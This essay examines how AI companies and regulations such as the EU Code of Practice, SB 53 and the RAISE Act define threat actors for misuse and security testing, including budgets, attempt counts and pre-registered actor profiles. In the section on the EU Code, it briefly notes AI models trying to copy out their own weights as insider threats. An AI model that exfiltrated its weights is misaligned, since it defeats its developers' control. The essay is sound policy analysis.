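Microsoft's testers can spend less than an attacker would and extrapolate to larger budgets. In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds at 10% of hacking tasks with a budget of $10 per task, 20% with $100 and 30% with $1,000. If the trend continued, it would succeed at 50% with $100,000 and 80% with $100m. Testers could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on what they take "well-resourced" to mean. The extrapolation could also be wrong, because the trend might stop just above the tested budgets, at $2,000 for example.

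Of the three, only Meta mentions laboratories in its promise. Its question sets for Code World Model contain nothing comparable, but Meta assessed that model under an older framework, so this doesn't show that it broke the promise.

The UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed at more hacking tasks on larger budgets, which is a good reason for testers to publish what they spent. Suppose two system cards each report that a model completed 40% of the same hacking tasks, but one company spent $5 per task and the other $5,000. The first model is a serious problem if the attacker is a student, who can afford $5. The second may be useful only to a ransomware gang or a state, at least until prices fall. A reader who sees only "40%" would reasonably assume that the models are equally dangerous.

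Zhang recommends giving participants time to get used to the test environment, since they may spend the first hours working out where everything is. Losing those hours matters much more for a participant who has only a day than for an attacker who plans for months.

### Five attempts or a hundred

Some testers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call the result pass@5 when the model gets five attempts and pass@100 when it gets a hundred. The number of attempts can determine whether a model looks dangerous.

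If a model's attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 99.4% |

A model with a 1% chance per attempt looks nearly useless after five tries but succeeds more often than not after a hundred.

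If each attempt costs $20 and takes two hours, five attempts would cost $100 and take ten hours, so a student could make them over a weekend. This is the lowest tier on Zhang's scale for both money and time. A hundred attempts would cost $2,000 and take 200 hours, or just over eight days without a break. That is the second tier for money and the third for time, and suits a patient criminal better than an impulsive student.

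Someone who can run ten attempts at once would finish all hundred in 20 hours. They would be back in the lowest tier for time, but would need enough technical skill to run the attempts in parallel. A test with a hundred attempts therefore doesn't represent a single type of actor, since an attacker can use technical skill to save time.

Attackers must also be able to recognise a success. Someone looking for a flaw in a browser can run every attempt on their own computer and see at once whether the attack works, so 99 failures do them little harm beyond the $2,000 spent. Failures are riskier against a company's live network, where the third might alert the security staff, so pass@5 may overstate that attacker's chance of success.

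In biology, a hundred attempts could produce a hundred different sets of instructions, of which one works. A student who can't tell which one would have to try them in a laboratory, which would take nearly two years at a week each. A state programme with 20 teams could do it in five weeks. Both could generate the hundred answers in an afternoon, but pass@100 on a written biology test comes much closer to describing what the state programme could do than what the student could do.

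An average success rate across tasks can hide how much a threat actor gains from repeated attempts. A model might succeed in 1% of its attempts on a test of 100 tasks. If it has a 1% chance on every task, a hundred attempts at each should solve about 63 of them. But if it always solves one task and never solves the other 99, extra attempts add nothing, and a patient criminal who makes many attempts has no advantage over a student who makes few.

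## Legal requirements and the case for more precise descriptions

Developers choose most of their test settings themselves, but those that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must match their testing effort to the people who might misuse the model. This rule is in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of three chapters that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and this chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

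### Threat actors in the EU Code

A company that signs the Code must set a Security Goal that names the threat actors its security has to stop. The goal must cover insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the company expects.

The Code's glossary describes the second group as attackers who are roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals, spend several months and up to €1m on the operation, and have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This description is almost identical to RAND's OC3, except that the budget is in euros rather than dollars. Insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who have taken a job at the company, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights.

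The required minimum doesn't include states, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack, though it must consider how capable its models are and will soon become. One company could therefore plan for ten professionals while another with a similar model planned for an intelligence service, but the first would have to explain why no state would want its model.

The Code is less direct about people who misuse a model. A company must write scenarios for how harm could occur, model the routes to it, and estimate its likelihood and severity. None of these steps explicitly requires the company to describe an actor, and the company decides how detailed its scenarios should be. But an appendix on testing requires the company to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" could. Testers can't match the abilities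 of actors the scenario doesn't describe, so in practice the company has to describe them.

The appendix requires state-of-the-art elicitation in every case, even when the threat actor is weak. If the scenario concerns a biology student who can only type questions, testers should still consider giving the model better tools or training it further. The Code also suggests documenting how the test setting differs from the real world. For example, a developer could note that its trial lasted two days, while an attacker might have a year.

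The Code's list of things that can make a model risky includes the number, capacity and motivation of the people who might misuse the model. Of these three, Zhang's six attributes cover only capacity.

The Code's thresholds, called risk tiers, don't have to specify a threat actor. Signatories must define them by what a model can do and make them measurable. A signatory could therefore set a threshold without an actor, run a test that simulates a student, and name a crime syndicate in its Security Goal.

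The duty to set a Security Goal ends when a company publishes a model's weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. This is sensible because nobody needs to steal weights that are already public. The testing rules still apply, and they matter more for published models because the developer can't recall the weights.

Much of what a company writes under the Code goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public. The AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model. The report explains how the company ran its tests and elicited the model's abilities, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. The public receives summaries, from which the company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A company could therefore describe its threat actors fully to the AI Office while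 publishing very little about them.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. As Anthropic summarises it, the law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also covers incident reports and whistleblower protection, but leaves companies flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures.

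California's SB 53 doesn't seem to require developers to describe a threat actor. Anthropic's summary of the law doesn't mention such a requirement, and Zhang writes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about weapons and cyber misuse without prescribing technical methods. OpenAI's compliance document for the law also suggests this, because it defines the risks it covers by the amount of harm, regardless of who causes it.

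New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Zhang lists it with SB 53 as a law that requires safety frameworks, but doesn't mention a duty under either law to describe threat actors.

The difference between Europe and the two states may explain why METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. A company doing the minimum required in California could probably publish a framework that described threat actors only as "malicious actors".

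Making frameworks compulsory could make published descriptions last longer. Anthropic argues that the California law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments once models improve or competition grows. But a company that might have to defend its wording to a regulator also has a reason to keep it vague. A specific description, such as "a biology student with $500 and three months", lets a company test whether its model helps that person instead of arguing about what "malicious actors" means, but it also makes it easier for a critic to prove the company wrong.

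### The two compliance documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one document for legal requirements and another for their own policy. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework addresses SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, addresses legal requirements in California and the EU, and its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law.

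Zhang quotes the March 2026 version of Anthropic's compliance framework, which describes the same two kinds of weapons builders as the voluntary policy did that spring: people with basic technical backgrounds, and moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Zhang's survey lists three other descriptions only under the voluntary policy, including "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors". These mostly concern whom safeguards should stop or how strong a developer's security needs to be.

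The compliance framework covers more kinds of danger than the voluntary policy. Anthropic says it includes cyber offence and radiological and nuclear threats, with tiers for assessing models. So when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it had cyber tiers in its compliance framework but no cyber threshold in its voluntary policy. Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in either document.

Having two documents also means they can diverge when one is revised. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the novel-weapons threshold in its voluntary policy to refer to a well-resourced team that might have millions of dollars. Unless the company also revised the compliance framework it wrote for regulators, that framework still describes a team with less money, and a model could be below one threshold and above the other.

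OpenAI names the same novices and experts in the weapons thresholds of both documents. Its cyber thresholds differ more. In the second of three tiers, OpenAI describes a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks. The High threshold in the Preparedness Framework has nearly the same wording about bottlenecks but doesn't mention an actor.

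The addition partly clarifies whose bottlenecks matter. A five-person ransomware gang is a small organisation, but a large state hacking unit isn't. A student working alone isn't one either, at least in the ordinary sense, so a model that let one student do the work of a whole gang wouldn't clearly fit the tier. OpenAI would surely still treat such a model as dangerous. The addition also doesn't define "small", so the organisation could have five members or fifty.

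The compliance document also leaves out the Preparedness Framework's references to "terrorists", "professional hackers" and "unilateral actors", and mentions only "malicious actors". Its security section lists measures against insiders, such as screening and monitoring staff, but doesn't specify any type of outside thief. OpenAI calls the document a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU, so the AI Office may have a version that does. The omission therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has ignored the EU's rule about Security Goals.

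| Subject | Voluntary framework | Compliance document | Actor in the compliance document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons thresholds, spring 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; expert-backed teams | The same | Unchanged |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks, spring 2026 | No threshold | Tiers, but no attacker in Zhang's survey | Still missing |
| OpenAI, weapons thresholds | Novices; experts | The same | Unchanged |
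| OpenAI, second-highest cyber level | None in the threshold | "Small organizations" | Clearer |
| OpenAI, highest cyber level | "Unilateral actors" in the explanation | None | Vaguer |
| OpenAI, people whom misuse safeguards should stop | "Terrorists"; "professional hackers" | None named | Vaguer |

### What outside graders found

Outside reviewers have mostly criticised how companies analyse risk in general, but their criticisms also apply to how companies describe threat actors. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in December 2025, complained that companies didn't attach measurable conditions to words like "severe". The same problem affects words used to describe threat actors, such as "well-resourced".

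The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic hadn't explained how it defined the capability thresholds in a version of its policy that it has since replaced. That version did give an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of the relevant background for its lower weapons threshold, so describing the actor evidently isn't enough to make a threshold clear.

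Zhang cites earlier reviews that also found that companies rarely stated in numbers how much risk they would accept and didn't identify risks systematically. Zhang adds that under ISO 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, identifying a risk includes understanding its sources and the scenarios in which it could happen. For misuse, the source is a person or a group, so a company that hasn't described that person or group hasn't finished identifying the risk, which is the first step of the assessment.

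These reviews grade documents, so they can't show that companies with precise descriptions make safer decisions. A company could write an excellent profile of an attacker without using it to make decisions.

### Fixing the profile before the test

Zhang claims that nobody can reliably interpret the results of tests that don't specify an actor, and that without a common way to describe actors, nobody can compare results across companies.

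Suppose two companies test the same model on the same written task. The first recruits biology students, whose success rate rises from 5% to 15% with the model. The second recruits biologists with doctorates, whose rate rises from 60% to 66%. The first company could truthfully report that the model tripled the success rate, and the second could report that it raised the rate by a tenth. A reader who didn't know who took part would conclude that the first company had tested a far more dangerous model.

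Zhang proposes writing down the actor's profile before testing begins. Many researchers in medicine and economics publish a plan before a trial, stating what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Without one, they could look at the results first and report whichever comparison came out best.

A company with a vague threshold is similarly tempted to interpret it after seeing the results. If the threshold concerns "non-experts" and four of ten biology students successfully plan a weapon, a company that wants to release the model could decide that those four were too able to count. If all ten had failed, it would probably have accepted them as fair substitutes for non-experts. The company can't make this choice after the test if it writes the profile beforehand.

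The comparison with medicine has limits, because developers test new models every few months and can rewrite the profile between tests, as Anthropic did shortly before it published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. A written profile makes such changes visible, though it can't prevent them. The European Commission's Code also requires companies to record how and why they changed their frameworks.

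Zhang also points to agencies that rate companies' environmental and social records. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that the correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Each agency had chosen its own attributes to rate, and this difference in scope explained 38% of the disagreement. The researchers had to construct a common list of attributes before they could compare the ratings.

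That example supports Zhang's argument less strongly than it first appears to. Differences in scope explained only 38% of the disagreement, so agreeing on what to rate would have left most of it unresolved. Two AI companies could use the same six attributes to describe a threat actor and still get different results because they chose different tasks or scored them differently.

Zhang argues that a shared scheme requires companies to share only a vocabulary. Some companies may feel that it would also force them to worry about the same threat actors, but one could plan for a student and another for a ransomware gang, and readers could at least see that they disagreed.

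Under Zhang's proposal, a company would describe its actors on all six attributes in its safety framework, then explain in each system card how its tests reflected them. An independent body would check both documents and whether the company had run the tests as described. It could also record the results in a public database. Zhang compares this to ISO 9001, a quality management standard for which companies seek certification from outside auditors.

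An auditor could fairly easily confirm that a company had filled in all six attributes and recruited the right participants, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company had chosen the right actor. A company might therefore pass the audit with a careful profile of an actor it had no reason to consider a threat.

### Secrecy

Publishing a precise profile might help attackers. If a company announced that its security could stop ten professionals with €1m, a group with €5m might decide that an attack was worth trying. Zhang accepts that keeping test details secret can reduce such risks, but notes that it also makes independent checks harder.

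An actor's education, budget and timetable are usually less sensitive than a list of the steps where a model would help. The European Commission has already published its profile of the ten professionals in the Code's glossary. Companies could publish a range for each attribute and show auditors the exact profile and the sensitive steps.

Some arrangements already exist for sharing details with regulators and reviewers without publishing them. The AI Office can read documents that the public sees only in summary. Anthropic has rules for redacting its Risk Reports and for having outsiders review them, and it redacted an appendix from the public version of its first report under those rules. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

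Auditors also need the time and skill to question a confidential profile, because one that nobody challenges is little better than none. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

### Actors nobody expected

A company that tests whether a student with $500 could misuse its AI system might miss the risk from a retired chemist with a well-equipped garage. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. Zhang quotes him to argue for paying more attention to adversaries, but his point is also a reason not to trust a test built around a single adversary.

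With Zhang's scheme, a company can specify a range, such as anyone who plans for a month or less. The scheme also encourages testers to change one attribute at a time, which can reveal people whom a general label would hide. One example is a small extremist cell with little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and patience.

When a description gives a range, testers still have to choose which part of it to test. People with more skill, money and time should be able to do more with a model, but it may add less to what they could already do. In the example of the two companies, the biologists with the model succeeded far more often than the students, but the students' success rate rose by more. A company that tested only the most capable people in its range would learn the most that anyone in it could achieve, but could miss the people the model helps most. It should test both ends of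 the range, even though this costs more.

Another partial answer is the Code's requirement for some open-ended testing to look for abilities that nobody predicted. Experts who explore a model freely might notice that it is very good at planning laboratory work at home, and the company could then add the retired chemist to its profiles.

### False certainty

Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. RAND's third tier has a budget of $1m, and the EU Code's equivalent has €1m. The two amounts aren't equal, and both are clearly round figures that give a rough idea of scale. But a reader could take them literally and assume that an attack costing €1.1m was a different kind of attack from one costing €1m.

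Vague words don't remove this uncertainty. A developer that describes a threat actor as "well-resourced" still has to assume a specific budget when testing begins, but readers never learn the figure.

Testers can find out how much the exact budget matters by repeating the test with different ones. If a model stays below the threshold at €500,000, €1m and €2m, the choice among them hardly matters. If it stays below at €1m but crosses at €1.2m, the company should say so and treat the result as inconclusive. Repeating the test is easier for automated hacking tests than for an eight-week laboratory trial, which few companies would want to run three times.

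### Thresholds without an actor

A threshold based purely on capability may not need to describe a threat actor. At the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's compliance document, for example, the user may only have to state a general goal, so the user's skill hardly matters. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control concern what a model might do without permission, and may not involve a malicious person. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction by asking whether a model can replace a scarce weapons specialist.

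This objection is convincing for models that act alone but much weaker when a person has to do some of the work, because a set of instructions may be enough for a chemist and useless to a history teacher. Even when a threshold doesn't mention an actor, testers have to decide how many attempts to allow and how much to spend. The European Commission's Code defines its tiers by capabilities but also requires testers to match the abilities of likely misusers.

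### Rules that could become outdated

A legal requirement for detailed profiles might also become outdated quickly. Anthropic wants a US federal transparency law that is flexible enough not to lock in technical approaches that may stop making sense. For example, one person with a good hacking model may soon be able to do the work of the EU's ten professionals. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases, but two years is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

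Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by letting each company choose which actors to plan for and requiring it to state its choice. A company that had planned for ten professionals could then switch to planning for one person with a hacking model as soon as its own tests justified the change, and explain the change in its next update.
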